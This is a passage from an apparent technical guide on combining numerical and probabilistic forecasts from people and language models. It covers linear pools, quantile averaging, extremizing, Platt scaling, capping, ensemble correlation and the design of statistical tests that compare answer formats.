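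Four models that assumed different transmission rates simulated an outbreak in a population of 1,000. Two of them also assumed that immunity wears off, which can cause a second wave, so total cases over a year tended to be either 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both peaks, but the quantile average moved the second peak to between 1,000 and 1,500. The linear pool had the better CRPS for 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the worst single week, waning immunity had little effect and the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Here the quantile average scored better 54% of the time, and 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

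The forecasters' calibration matters too. The next table shows how often a combined 80% interval would contain the outcome, calculated for two forecasters who each state a standard deviation of 1 and whose errors are independent.

| True size of each forecaster's errors | One forecaster alone | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| Twice as large | 48% | 63% | 80% |
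| Three times as large | 33% | 45% | 71% |

Both methods give intervals that are too wide when the forecasters are calibrated and their errors are independent, and the linear pool's intervals are the wider of the two. When the forecasters are overprecise, as language models usually are, the linear pool's extra width offsets much of the overprecision. When they are underconfident, both intervals are too wide and the narrower one is better. Shared errors lower the coverage of both methods, because averaging then cancels less of the error and the forecasters disagree less.

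The gap between the two growth forecasts is evidence about which case applies. If both forecasters were calibrated and had independent errors, their means would differ by four points or more on only about one question in 200. This gap suggests that at least one of them is overprecise, so the quantile average's interval of 0.7% to 3.3% is hard to defend.

### What the comparisons found

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the quantile average with the linear pool on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for US growth and inflation. The quantile average did better, even when the linear pool was already overconfident. The shape of the quantile average can therefore make up for some of its narrowness.

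Cooke's *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* gives the strongest evidence against averaging quantiles, from 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles. Tests at the 5% level rejected the quantile average as miscalibrated in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2. A perfectly calibrated method would be rejected in two or three studies by chance, so chance can't explain the 28 rejections. Tests can miss bad calibration when a study has few questions, so the linear pool's 2 rejections don't show that it is well calibrated.

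Results for statistical models' forecasts also differ by subject. In the M4 competition, which compared methods for forecasting data series, averaging the endpoints of intervals mostly made them too wide, according to *CALQA* (2026). *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites a study in which the quantile average beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases. In finance, *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods of forecasting extreme losses. Averaging probabilities was one of only three combination methods that passed every calibration test on all six indices.

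Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, compared the methods on weekly forecasts of US deaths from COVID-19. The quantile average was 5.5% more accurate than the linear pool for the country as a whole, but 5.0% less accurate on average over all 52 series (the country, the states and the District of Columbia). The national result comes from a single series, so the state results are better evidence.

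Taylor and Meng also proposed averaging the curves along a slanted line, as a compromise between the quantile average, which uses a horizontal line, and the linear pool, which uses a vertical one. They chose the angle that worked best on past data. This method improved on the linear pool by 0.8%, compared with 1.9% for taking the median forecast and 2.8% for dropping the forecasts with the highest and lowest means before pooling.

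Another advantage of the median is that, with an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of the probabilities at each value gives the same curve as taking the median of the values at each quantile, so there is no need to choose between the two methods. Hora and colleagues, in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), found that the median is also better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But the median can discard real disagreement. If three forecasters give normal curves of equal width with means of 0, 4 and 5, the median is the curve with mean 4.

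The time horizon may explain some of the conflicting results. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that the linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where the models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool did best.

### What each format allows

Analysts can't always choose the method freely, because the answer format determines which numbers they have.

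| Format | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | Impossible | Impossible |
| Interval | Only after assuming a full curve | Yes, for the two ends, if the confidence levels match |
| Quantiles | Only after filling in a full curve | Yes, if the levels match |
| Bins | Yes, if the bins match | Only after estimating the quantiles |

A program that averages the numbers it receives will therefore apply different methods to different formats. Shandross and colleagues' software does this by default, producing the quantile average from quantiles and the linear pool from bins. For the two growth forecasters, it would put the chance of growth between 1% and 3% at about 68% if they gave quantiles and at 16% if they gave bins. A comparison of quantiles and bins that scores only the combined forecasts would partly measure the difference between these two ways of averaging.

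**Single values.** An analyst can average single values or take their median, but the result is only a central estimate. The average of forecasters' medians is the median of the distribution formed by averaging their quantiles. The average of their means is the mean of the combined distribution, whether the analyst averages quantiles or probabilities. If some forecasters give medians and others give means, the average is neither the median nor the mean of the combined distribution. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* found that economists summarize their distributions in different ways, and that their single values tend to be more optimistic than the middle of their own distributions.

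The spread of single-value forecasts does not measure uncertainty. Ten economists who all expect growth of 2% could each consider anything from −2% to 6% plausible. The same applies to repeated answers from a language model. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) asks a model five times how many days a company merger will take to complete and uses the median, which protects the forecast against one wild answer. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) treats the spread of a model's repeated answers as its predictive distribution and estimates the quantiles from the model's internal state. This distribution describes which numbers the model would write, and only a comparison with outcomes can show whether it is calibrated.

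If every forecaster's 90% interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile, averaging the low ends and the high ends separately is the same as averaging quantiles. The width of the resulting interval is the average of the individual widths, however far apart the intervals are. For example, averaging the intervals 0–1 and 100–101 gives 50–51. An analyst should therefore check for intervals that don't overlap before averaging them.

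The linear pool needs each forecaster's probabilities at the same values, but forecasters who give quantiles report different values. Shandross and colleagues' software first draws a smooth curve through each forecaster's quantiles and adds tails, which are normal unless the user chooses another shape. It then takes an equal number of samples from each curve, pools them and calculates the combined quantiles from the pooled samples.

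If forecasters used different bins, an analyst can still average their cumulative probabilities at any edges the bins share. For example, if one forecaster's edges are $3.50, $4.00 and $4.50 and another's are $3.00, $4.00 and $5.00, the analyst can combine only their probabilities of a price below $4.00 without guessing.

### The scale matters again

If one forecaster expects 100 cases of a disease and another expects 10,000, their average is 5,050 on a linear scale and 1,000 on a logarithmic one. Averaging quantiles requires the same choice of scale. The table assumes that 100 and 10,000 are medians and that both forecasts are normal on a log10 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

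| Method | p10 | p50 | p90 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average, linear scale | 1,155 | 5,050 | 22,084 | 9,800 |
| Quantile average, logarithmic scale | 229 | 1,000 | 4,373 | 1,940 |
| Linear pool, either scale | 38 | 1,000 | 26,400 | 9,800 |

Averaging quantiles on the linear scale gives only a 10% chance of fewer than 1,155 cases, although one of the two forecasters is 98% sure there will be fewer. Averaging them on the logarithmic scale gives only a 10% chance of more than 4,373 cases, although the other forecaster thinks this is very likely. The linear pool is the same on both scales, because changing the scale doesn't change either forecaster's probability of, say, more than 1,000 cases. The only exception is that it can differ slightly if the analyst has to interpolate between quantiles, which depends on the scale.

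### What Metaculus does

Metaculus combines forecasts on numerical questions with a linear pool, which averages the forecasters' distributions. For yes/no questions, it takes the median. The community forecast on its website also gives more weight to recent forecasts.

The linear pool suits the log-based scores that Metaculus uses. If one of ten forecasters gives the outcome a high density, the pool's density there is at least a tenth as high, so the pool's log score can be at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 below that of its best member. The quantile average has no such limit. In the growth example, the linear pool does better when one of the forecasters is right. If growth turns out to be 0%, as the first forecaster expected, its log score is −1.61, compared with −2.92 for the quantile average. The quantile average does better when the truth lies between the forecasts. If growth is 2%, it scores −0.92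 and the linear pool scores −2.92.

### Extremizing a number

Both methods keep the mean at the average of the forecasters' means, which can be too cautious for the same reason that averaged probabilities are. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 bicycles a month. One forecaster knows about an extra order for 10, another knows about a different order for 10, and both forecast 110. The average is 110, but the correct forecast, counting both orders, is 120.

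As with probabilities, the remedy is to move the average away from the prior. The formula that Satopää and Ungar use for numbers has the same form as the earlier one for log-odds:

combined forecast = μ₀ + a × (average forecast − μ₀),

where μ₀ is the value that people would expect without any special evidence, 100 bicycles in the example. The correct a is 2 for separate orders and 1 for a shared one. An a below 1 moves the average back towards μ₀, which helps if forecasters overreact to their evidence.

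Satopää and Ungar first tested this on five simulated forecasters. When the forecasters shared no information, the best value of a was 5.0, and extremizing cut the mean squared error from 0.72 for the simple average to 0.20. When the forecasters shared most of their information, the best value was 1.3 and the error fell only from 0.83 to 0.78.

They then used statistical models to predict the strength of 1,030 samples of concrete from their age and ingredients. For two models that used different inputs, extremizing reduced the error from 156 to 133. For two models with overlapping inputs, it reduced the error from 177 to 170. A single model with all the inputs had an error of 111, so extremizing removed about half of the extra error that came from splitting the inputs between the first two models. Neither test involved human forecasters or language models.

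The choice of scale also matters here. Suppose an outbreak of this kind usually causes 1,000 cases, and two forecasters with separate evidence both say 400. With a = 2, the formula gives −200 cases, while the same formula applied to the logarithms gives 160.

This formula moves only the centre of the forecast. To correct the width as well, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) recommends the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the pool's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve. One such curve turns a cumulative probability p into 3p² − 2p³, which moves it away from 50%. In the growth example, the linear pool's 80% interval runs from −0.8% to 4.8%, and this curve would narrow it to between −0.3% and 4.3%. Fitting the curve requires past outcomes, and the results are mixed. In Taylor and Meng's COVID-19 data, the method was the most accurate for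 the national series, where it was 14.6% better than the plain linear pool, but it was 1.4% worse than that pool on average over all 52 series.

### Choosing a method

The linear pool is the safer default when the forecasters' calibration is unknown, particularly if an unexpectedly high or low outcome would be harmful. When it goes wrong, its interval is usually too wide, while the quantile average can assign almost no probability to an outcome that one of the forecasters expects. If there are five or more forecasters and the extreme forecasts look like mistakes, dropping the most extreme ones before pooling, or taking the median, is a sensible way to limit the extra width.

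The quantile average is better when past results show that the forecasters' intervals are wide enough and their disagreements are mostly noise. For quantities that can multiply, the quantile average should normally use logarithms. None of the comparisons tested distributions from language models, so the case for using the linear pool with these models rests on their narrow intervals and on evidence from human experts. Extremizing a number is worth trying only with enough resolved questions to estimate the parameter a, and the estimate is safest when the same forecasters repeatedly answer the same kind of question.

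## Combining many forecasts from similar models

Crowds are accurate because their members make different mistakes. A hundred forecasts of the same event from one language model are inexpensive to collect, but they mostly repeat the same mistakes. Models from different companies share mistakes too, since they learn from much of the same text and often read the same news before answering.

### Averaging removes only the errors that differ

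Suppose each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is 1/n² times the sum of n variances (σ² each) and n(n − 1) covariances (ρσ² each), which simplifies to

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as the number of forecasts, n, grows, but the first stays the same. The table shows the share of a single forecast's error variance that remains after averaging.

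| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the gain from averaging repeated runs of one model. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs OpenAI's o3 model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news on its own. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the average of ten had 0.1140. The median and the trimmed mean scored within 0.0002 of the average.

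Averaging ten runs removes nine-tenths of the variance between runs, so the 0.0042 gain implies that this variance is about 0.0047, a typical spread of 7 percentage points. Five runs would then score about 0.1145, and an unlimited number about 0.1135. The remaining 0.1135 comes from uncertainty that nobody could remove and mistakes that all the runs share.

Averaging helps even less when a model's answers vary less between runs. Jhang's two identical requests to GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers that differed by 2.3 points on average. If the differences follow a bell curve, averaging could improve the Brier score by at most about 0.0004. The requests did not include a news search, which is one source of variation between runs.

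Taking the mean of a model's repeated forecasts is about as accurate as taking the median. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked 12 models to forecast Metaculus questions from 2024 five times each. The mean had the better Brier score for eight models and the median for three, with one tie, and the largest difference was 0.007. Interest in combining machine forecasts had grown after *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reported that several models together rivalled a human crowd. Lu points out that the 2024 study used only about 30 questions.

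### Agreement between runs is weak evidence

If five runs all answer 80%, the error that varies between runs is small, but the error they share could still be large. All five may have found strong evidence, or all five may have read the same mistaken article.

A combined forecast should be more extreme than the forecasts it combines only if they are based on separate evidence (see the section on extremizing). Treating five answers of 80% as separate evidence, with a prior of 50%, would multiply odds of 4 to 1 together five times and give 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If the true probability were 80%, forecasting 99.9% instead of 80% would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.160 to 0.200 and the expected log score from −0.50 to −1.39.

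An analyst needs resolved questions to estimate the shared error. The spread between runs doesn't measure it, because a model that makes the same mistake in every run has no spread.

### What happened as Metaculus's teams grew

Metaculus tested the effect of team size by ranking the programs in its spring 2026 tournament on questions that the professionals did not answer, then combining the top 2, the top 3 and so on. The best single program had a head-to-head score of −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of 2 to 10 programs scored around −2. The ten-program team scored −1.25 in the main analysis. The four-program team had the highest score, but the differences between small teams were too noisy to rank them. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten programs and levelled off at around 50 programs.

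The summer tournament had the same pattern. Wilson reports that the top ten programs scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. On yes/no questions, −12.08 would mean that the large team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 11% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did.

The variance formula does not predict this decline because it assumes equally good forecasters, in which case adding members may stop helping but cannot make the forecast worse. Here, each new member ranked lower than those before it. Suppose ten strong programs give an event an 8% chance and 90 weaker ones give it 20%. The median, which Metaculus uses for yes/no questions, is 20% for all 100 programs. If the event doesn't happen, the full team scores 14 points lower than the ten strong programs would alone.

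Many of the programs were also near-copies of each other. More than 60 of the 173 entrants in the spring were Metaculus's own and ran the same prompt with different models and search tools. Eleven of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1. A median counts each program in such a group as a separate vote, although the whole group provides little more information than one program.

The best forecasting programs also use similar models. Metaculus found that the ten highest-ranked program makers who answered its spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Combining their forecasts therefore improves accuracy less than it would if their programs used less similar models.

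### Different evidence helps more than extra answers

A forecaster can improve a combination without being very accurate if its errors differ from those of the other forecasters. Alur and colleagues compared their system with market prices on 1,610 questions drawn from 322 prediction markets. The system's Brier score was 0.126, clearly worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight and the market the rest scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier market questions, the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and adding the market's price to the system's forecast made the score slightly worse, at 0.079.

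Alur and colleagues also gave the ten forecasts to a further model, a supervisor, to see whether it could do better than their average. When the supervisor only read the forecasts and wrote its own, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average's 0.1140, because it tended to give too much weight to unusual opinions. When it could look for the points on which the runs disagreed, search for new facts to settle them, and replace the average only if it was highly confident, the score improved to 0.1125.

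Developers of forecasting programs mix model families in the hope that the models will make different errors. The best open-source program in the spring tournament includes xAI's Grok because Grok's answers correlate less with those of the other models. Giving one model several personalities seems to be a poor substitute. Metaculus reports that this brought little or no improvement in one program and in an unpublished experiment with 30 questions.

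In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights*, Jozefiak (2026) compared five agents given different roles and information with five identical agents. The diverse team won on 9 of 14 nights, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.0275 for the identical team (lower is better). Chance alone would produce at least 9 wins about a fifth of the time, and a constant forecast did as well as either team, so this is very weak evidence that diversity improves forecasts.

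### Platt scaling step by step

Averaging can't correct an error that all the answers share, but a program can estimate the error from past outcomes and remove it. Platt scaling does this for probabilities that are consistently too cautious, too extreme, too high or too low. It has four steps:

1. Collect the model's forecasts on resolved questions, with the outcomes.
2. Convert each forecast to log-odds.
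3. Find the slope a and the intercept b for which the corrected log-odds, a × log-odds + b, give the best total log score on those questions.
4. For a new forecast, apply the same a and b and convert the result back to a probability.

A forecast of 30% has log-odds of ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. A correction with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of 0 multiplies this by 1.73 to give −1.47, so the corrected probability is 1/(1 + e^1.47), or about 19%.

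Platt scaling with an intercept of 0 and a slope above 1 is the extremizing formula with a base point of 50%. Alur and colleagues prove that extremizing the logarithmic pool is the same as applying Platt scaling without an intercept to the geometric mean of the odds. A nonzero intercept moves the base point away from 50%. The same slope needs an intercept of 0.52 for a base point of 33%, which is the share of yes/no questions that resolved Yes in the spring tournament.

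| Original forecast | Corrected, intercept 0 | Corrected, intercept 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 19% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% |

A slope below 1 moves forecasts towards the base point, which is the opposite of extremizing and the right correction for an overconfident model.

### How much Platt scaling gained

In Metaculus's analysis of forecasts from the first half of 2025, Platt scaling improved the programs' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes/no questions is about as large as the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races.

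Platt scaling is also the final stage of the AIA Forecaster, with a fixed slope of √3 ≈ 1.73 and no intercept. It improved the score of the averaged forecast from ten runs from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging gave. Extremizing the logarithmic pool by the same factor gave 0.1085. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

Alur and colleagues attribute this gain to hedging by o3, not to separate evidence in the runs. On that explanation, it doesn't contradict the warning against extremizing repeated answers. Asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold a 14-year-old world record a month later, the model reached 98% and then lowered its answer to 97% to allow for unknowns. Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. The correction is justified because forecasts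 on resolved questions were too close to 50%, which agreement between the runs could not have shown.

The slope of √3 comes from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining the forecasts of different experts. The paper's assumptions don't describe ten runs of one model, so the slope's success here is partly luck. Alur and colleagues used √3 to avoid tuning the slope to their own test. When they instead fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and almost half of the gain disappeared. The slope that would have worked best on the test was 2.27.

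Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, was overconfident in Dai and Wang's tests, and most models give numerical ranges that are too narrow. A slope fitted to o3's percentages on news questions would make these overconfident answers worse, so the slope needs refitting when the model, question type or answer format changes.

### Comparing corrected models with uncorrected people

Correcting only one side's forecasts can change which side wins a comparison. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, and its makers reported that it had beaten the crowd. But they had not applied the same correction to the crowd's combined forecast, which may also have been too cautious. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result,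 and the system's news search may have returned articles published after the forecast date.

Alur and colleagues answered this objection in their own comparison by applying Platt scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts as well. The median superforecaster forecast scored 0.1110 without correction. The AIA Forecaster still scored better over a wide range of slopes, including 1.72, the best slope for the superforecasters. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the test used questions whose outcomes were already known. About 1.65% of the search results contained information from after the forecast date. Replacing every heavily affected forecast with 50% changed the score by only 0.0007, so this leaked information doesn't explain the result.

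The superforecasters' best slope is almost the same as the √3 used for the model, but probably for a different reason. An average of eight superforecasters answered each question, largely on their own, so part of their evidence was separate. Ten runs of one model have much less separate evidence, so their slope mostly corrects for forecasts that are too close to 50%.

### Capping

Capping means limiting forecasts to a range such as 2% to 98%. It limits the harm from gross errors, such as reading an old article as new, mixing up units or treating an open question as already settled. Averaging does not help if every run makes the same error. Platt scaling makes the error worse, because with a slope of 1.73 it turns a wrong 5% into 0.6%. A program that uses both Platt scaling and capping should therefore cap the forecast last.

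A cap helps only if near-certain answers are wrong often enough. Suppose a program forecasts 0.5% and the cap raises this to 2%. On Metaculus's scale, the cap lowers the score by 1.5 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by 139 points if it does. The cap therefore helps on average if more than about 1.1% of the events forecast at 0.5% happen. That is roughly twice the stated rate, so the cap lowers the average score of a program that is well calibrated at 0.5%.

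The evidence from tournaments is suggestive. Metaculus surveyed makers of forecasting programs after its fall 2025 tournament and received answers from 29 prize winners and 10 others. Among the winners, capping correlated with the score at r = 0.48 (p = 0.005), the strongest relationship that Metaculus found. But only 11 winners (38%) capped their forecasts, with seven in the top 15 and four in the bottom half.

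Metaculus also compared many other features with the scores. If an analyst tests 30 features that are unrelated to the scores, at least one will have a p-value of 0.005 or lower about 14% of the time. Makers who cap their forecasts may also be more careful in general. For these two reasons, the arithmetic is a better argument for capping than the correlation.

Capping forecasts discards information about how rare an event is. With a 2% minimum, a 1-in-100 risk and a 1-in-100,000 risk get the same forecast, and adding up the forecasts for fifty risks of 1 in 10,000 gives one expected disaster instead of 0.005. A cap suits a tournament in which most questions are ordinary. For rare events, it is better to store the uncapped forecast and look for gross errors directly, for example by having a second model check the question's dates, units and status.

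### Asking about each piece of evidence

All of these corrections begin with a finished forecast. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the model judge one piece of evidence at a time instead of giving a probability, and a program combines the judgments with Bayes' rule.

The program first sets a prior from historical data or, if that isn't possible, by asking the model without showing it any evidence. It then shows the model one item of evidence, such as a news article, without the others, and asks how strongly the item supports or opposes each possible answer. A fixed table converts the reply into likelihoods. When more than one option can be true, "strong support" means the item has an 85% chance of appearing if the option is true and a 15% chance if it is false. This multiplies the option's odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7.

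Suppose the prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One strongly supporting article raises the odds to 1.42 to 1, or 59%. A second raises them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If both articles quote the same press release, the second adds no evidence and the forecast should stay at 59%. The model therefore also labels the source behind each item, and the program keeps one item per source. The full method also weights each item by the kind of evidence.

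LEAP collects up to ten replies about each item and reduces the item's effect when they disagree, but doesn't increase it when they agree. This is sound because repeated answers show how noisy a judgment is but can't show that it is right.

For numbers, each item supplies a normal curve, and the program multiplies the curves together. This assumes that the items' errors are independent, and it can produce a very narrow forecast. If the prior and one item were the two growth forecasts in the previous section, with means of 0% and 4% and variances of 1, the result would have a mean of 2% and a variance of 0.5, a tenth of the linear pool's variance. LEAP discards an item more than four standard deviations from a prior based on data, but this item is exactly four away, so that rule would not remove it.

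Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single request that contained all the evidence, using 347 tasks and five models, most of them small, cheap versions. LEAP answered a larger share of tasks correctly with every model. Its Brier score was better with three models and nearly the same with the other two. They also ran a more detailed test with GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks.

| Method | Brier score |
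|---|---|
| All evidence in one request | 0.269 |
| The same, with LEAP's prior | 0.251 |
| Average of two such answers | 0.250 |
| Linear pool | 0.239 |
| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 |
| LEAP with one reply per item | 0.222 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 |

A second answer to the same request improved the score by only about 0.001, as the variance formula predicts for answers that share their errors. The prior was the most important part of LEAP, and without it LEAP did worse than the single request. Grouping by source was the next most important. The version with one reply per item used about as much text as the single request, and full LEAP used about twice as much.

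These results are promising but don't yet show that LEAP forecasts better than a well-built ensemble. Fewer than half of the 347 tasks were forecasts, and the rest were research questions with existing answers. The detailed comparison had 60 tasks and averaged two answers at most, without Platt scaling. GPT-5.4-mini was overconfident on these tasks, unlike o3 in the AIA Forecaster, which was too cautious. LEAP halved GPT-5.4-mini's overconfidence, so some of LEAP's advantage might disappear if the competing forecasts were first corrected with a fitted slope below 1.

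### Mixing answer formats in one ensemble

The answer format is another source of shared error. If a scale biases a model towards multiples of five or towards low numbers, a hundred answers on that scale will all be subject to the same bias. The AIA Forecaster, Lu's tests and the comparisons of LEAP each combined answers in a single format, so they can't show whether mixing formats helps. The closest evidence is Lu's finding that asking for a range before the probability worked slightly better than asking directly for a number and a confidence level.

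Averaging forecasts from two answer formats can cancel their errors when those errors are in opposite directions. Suppose a model would give an event a 20% chance if it were unbiased, but its answers tend to be three percentage points too low whatever the question. Asked for the chance that the event happens, it answers 17%. Asked for the chance that the event doesn't happen, it answers 77%, which implies a 23% chance that it does. The average of 17% and 23% is 20%. Averaging more answers to the first question alone would still give about 17%.

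Splitting ten requests between the two wordings costs no more than sending the same request ten times, and given the run-to-run spread in the AIA Forecaster, it would keep the full benefit of averaging. The program should convert all the answers to the probability of the same event before combining them, and fit the slope and intercept to the combined forecasts. Mixing formats can't help with an error in the evidence or a misreading of the question, because these would affect the answers in every format.

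## Testing whether one format is better than another

Few studies have put the same questions to the same forecasters in two formats, so much of the advice about formats is based on arithmetic. Such a test is easy to run with language models, but resolved questions are scarce, and tournament scores are a poor substitute.

### Why tournament scores don't settle it

The table shows the average head-to-head score Metaculus reports for its team of programs against the professionals on each type of question, with the number of questions in brackets.

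| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 (55) | −2.51 (63) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (17) | −5.02 (9) |
| Continuous numerical | −23.2 (21) | +3.47 (21) |

Within a year, numerical questions went from a clear weakness for the programs to the only type on which they outscored the professionals. This may not mean that models now do better with distributions than with percentages.

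However, the questions differ as well as the formats. Forecasting whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing takes different knowledge from forecasting how many cars Tesla will deliver. The scores also depend on how well the professionals did, and they may have found the numerical questions harder. And Metaculus combines yes/no and numerical answers by different methods.

Chance could explain much of the rest. The overall spring score of −1.25 had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If scores within each type varied that much, chance would typically move an average over 9 questions by about 6 points and an average over 21 by about 4.

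Software faults affected the 2025 scores too. Metaculus reported that many programs shared code that misread multiple-choice answers, and that it had to relaunch eight questions. The prompt for its own programs also left out the upper and lower limits of numerical questions, so some programs made forecasts that the platform rejected for being too far outside the range.

### Setting up a fair comparison

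Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model forecasts Tesla's deliveries better in percentages or in quantiles. A fair test has six steps:

1. Write down the questions, the model, its settings and the main score before collecting any answers.
2. Search the news once for each question and give every format the same text.
3. Ask for each format in separate sessions, several times per question.
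4. Convert the answers to a common form. Here, the quantiles become the chance that deliveries exceed each threshold in the percentage questions, by an interpolation rule chosen in advance.
5. Give every failed or unreadable answer a score.
6. Compare the formats question by question.

Which format appears better can depend on the score used. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example of 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no special skill on rare events, whose Brier score on the even-chance questions improves from 0.25 to 0.15, gets about 0.10 overall, which is better because lower scores are better. An average Brier score would therefore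 hide most of the benefit of a format that helps only with rare events. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration.

Dropping unreadable answers favors a format that fails on hard questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 answers about each of 500 cases in three tasks. They kept only the cases in which their program could read all 16, so one unreadable answer removed the whole case. GPT-5.6 Terra lost no cases, but Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of them in one task.

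It is better to retry failed answers, report the number of retries, and use a fallback forecast, such as the base rate, for any that still fail. If 5% of answers fail, and the fallback has a Brier score of 0.22 on questions where the model would have scored 0.11, the failures worsen the average score by 0.0055, which is as large as many of the gains that format tests are meant to detect.

Alur and colleagues subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each question, because comparing only the average scores wastes information when some questions are hard in every format. They then shift these differences so that their average is zero and draw 10,000 random samples from them to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. This method, a paired bootstrap, can detect a format that is slightly better on every question, even though separate confidence intervals for the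 two formats would probably overlap. Questions that depend on the same event, such as one election, should be sampled together.

Comparing many formats makes it more likely that one will seem better by chance. Five formats make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level could reach about 40%. *The Format is the Filter* (2026), a study of how models grade written answers, is a good template. It used the same 300 prompts for every format, resampled both the prompts and the repeated runs, and applied the Holm correction, which for ten pairs requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on.

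### How many questions it takes

The averaging, recalibration and prompt changes described so far mostly improved Brier scores by between 0.005 and 0.016. The number of questions needed to detect a gain g is roughly

n = 7.85 × s² / g²,

where s is the standard deviation of the score difference from question to question. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the targets in the worked example of *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

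The spread s depends mainly on how far apart the two formats' answers are. If the answers are f₁ and f₂, the difference between their Brier scores changes by 2(f₁ − f₂) depending on whether the event happens. The variance of that difference is therefore 4(f₁ − f₂)² × p(1 − p), where p is the true chance of the event. Strong systems get Brier scores of about 0.11, and a calibrated forecaster's score comes entirely from p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) averages about 0.11 for these systems.

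| Typical gap between the formats' answers | Gain of 0.005 | Gain of 0.010 | Gain of 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 350 | 90 | 35 |
| 10 points | 1,400 | 350 | 135 |
| 20 points | 5,500 | 1,400 | 540 |

The small numbers at the top right will rarely apply, because answers 5 points apart can differ by 0.016 in Brier score only if the worse format is typically about 18 points off. The bottom row is consistent with *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which calculated that it takes about 350 questions to show that a forecaster beats the market price by 0.02, and about four times as many to show an advantage of 0.01.

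Asking only once per question makes the test much less sensitive. In the AIA Forecaster's runs, the typical spread was 7 points, so two answers to the same question in the same format would differ by about 10 points through chance alone. If the formats themselves move the answers by 5 points, detecting a gain of 0.005 would take about 1,700 questions with one answer per format, but about 480 with the average of ten. Averaging needs more requests, but those are easier to get than resolved questions. Metaculus's whole spring tournament had 297 scored questions. Scoring the single answers as well is useful because averaging hides whether a format makes answers more erratic.

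Small tests often can't show which format is better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ten pairs of set-ups on 94 shared prediction markets. Seven of the ten 95% intervals for the difference in Brier score included zero. The other three excluded zero in a bootstrap, but a paired t-test on the same data gave p-values of about 0.08.

A result that is not significant doesn't show that two formats are equally good. To show that, the analyst has to state in advance the smallest difference that matters and then show that the true difference is smaller. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) sets this limit at 2% of the Brier score. For a score of 0.11, the limit is 0.0022, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,800 questions even if the formats' answers were only 5 points apart.

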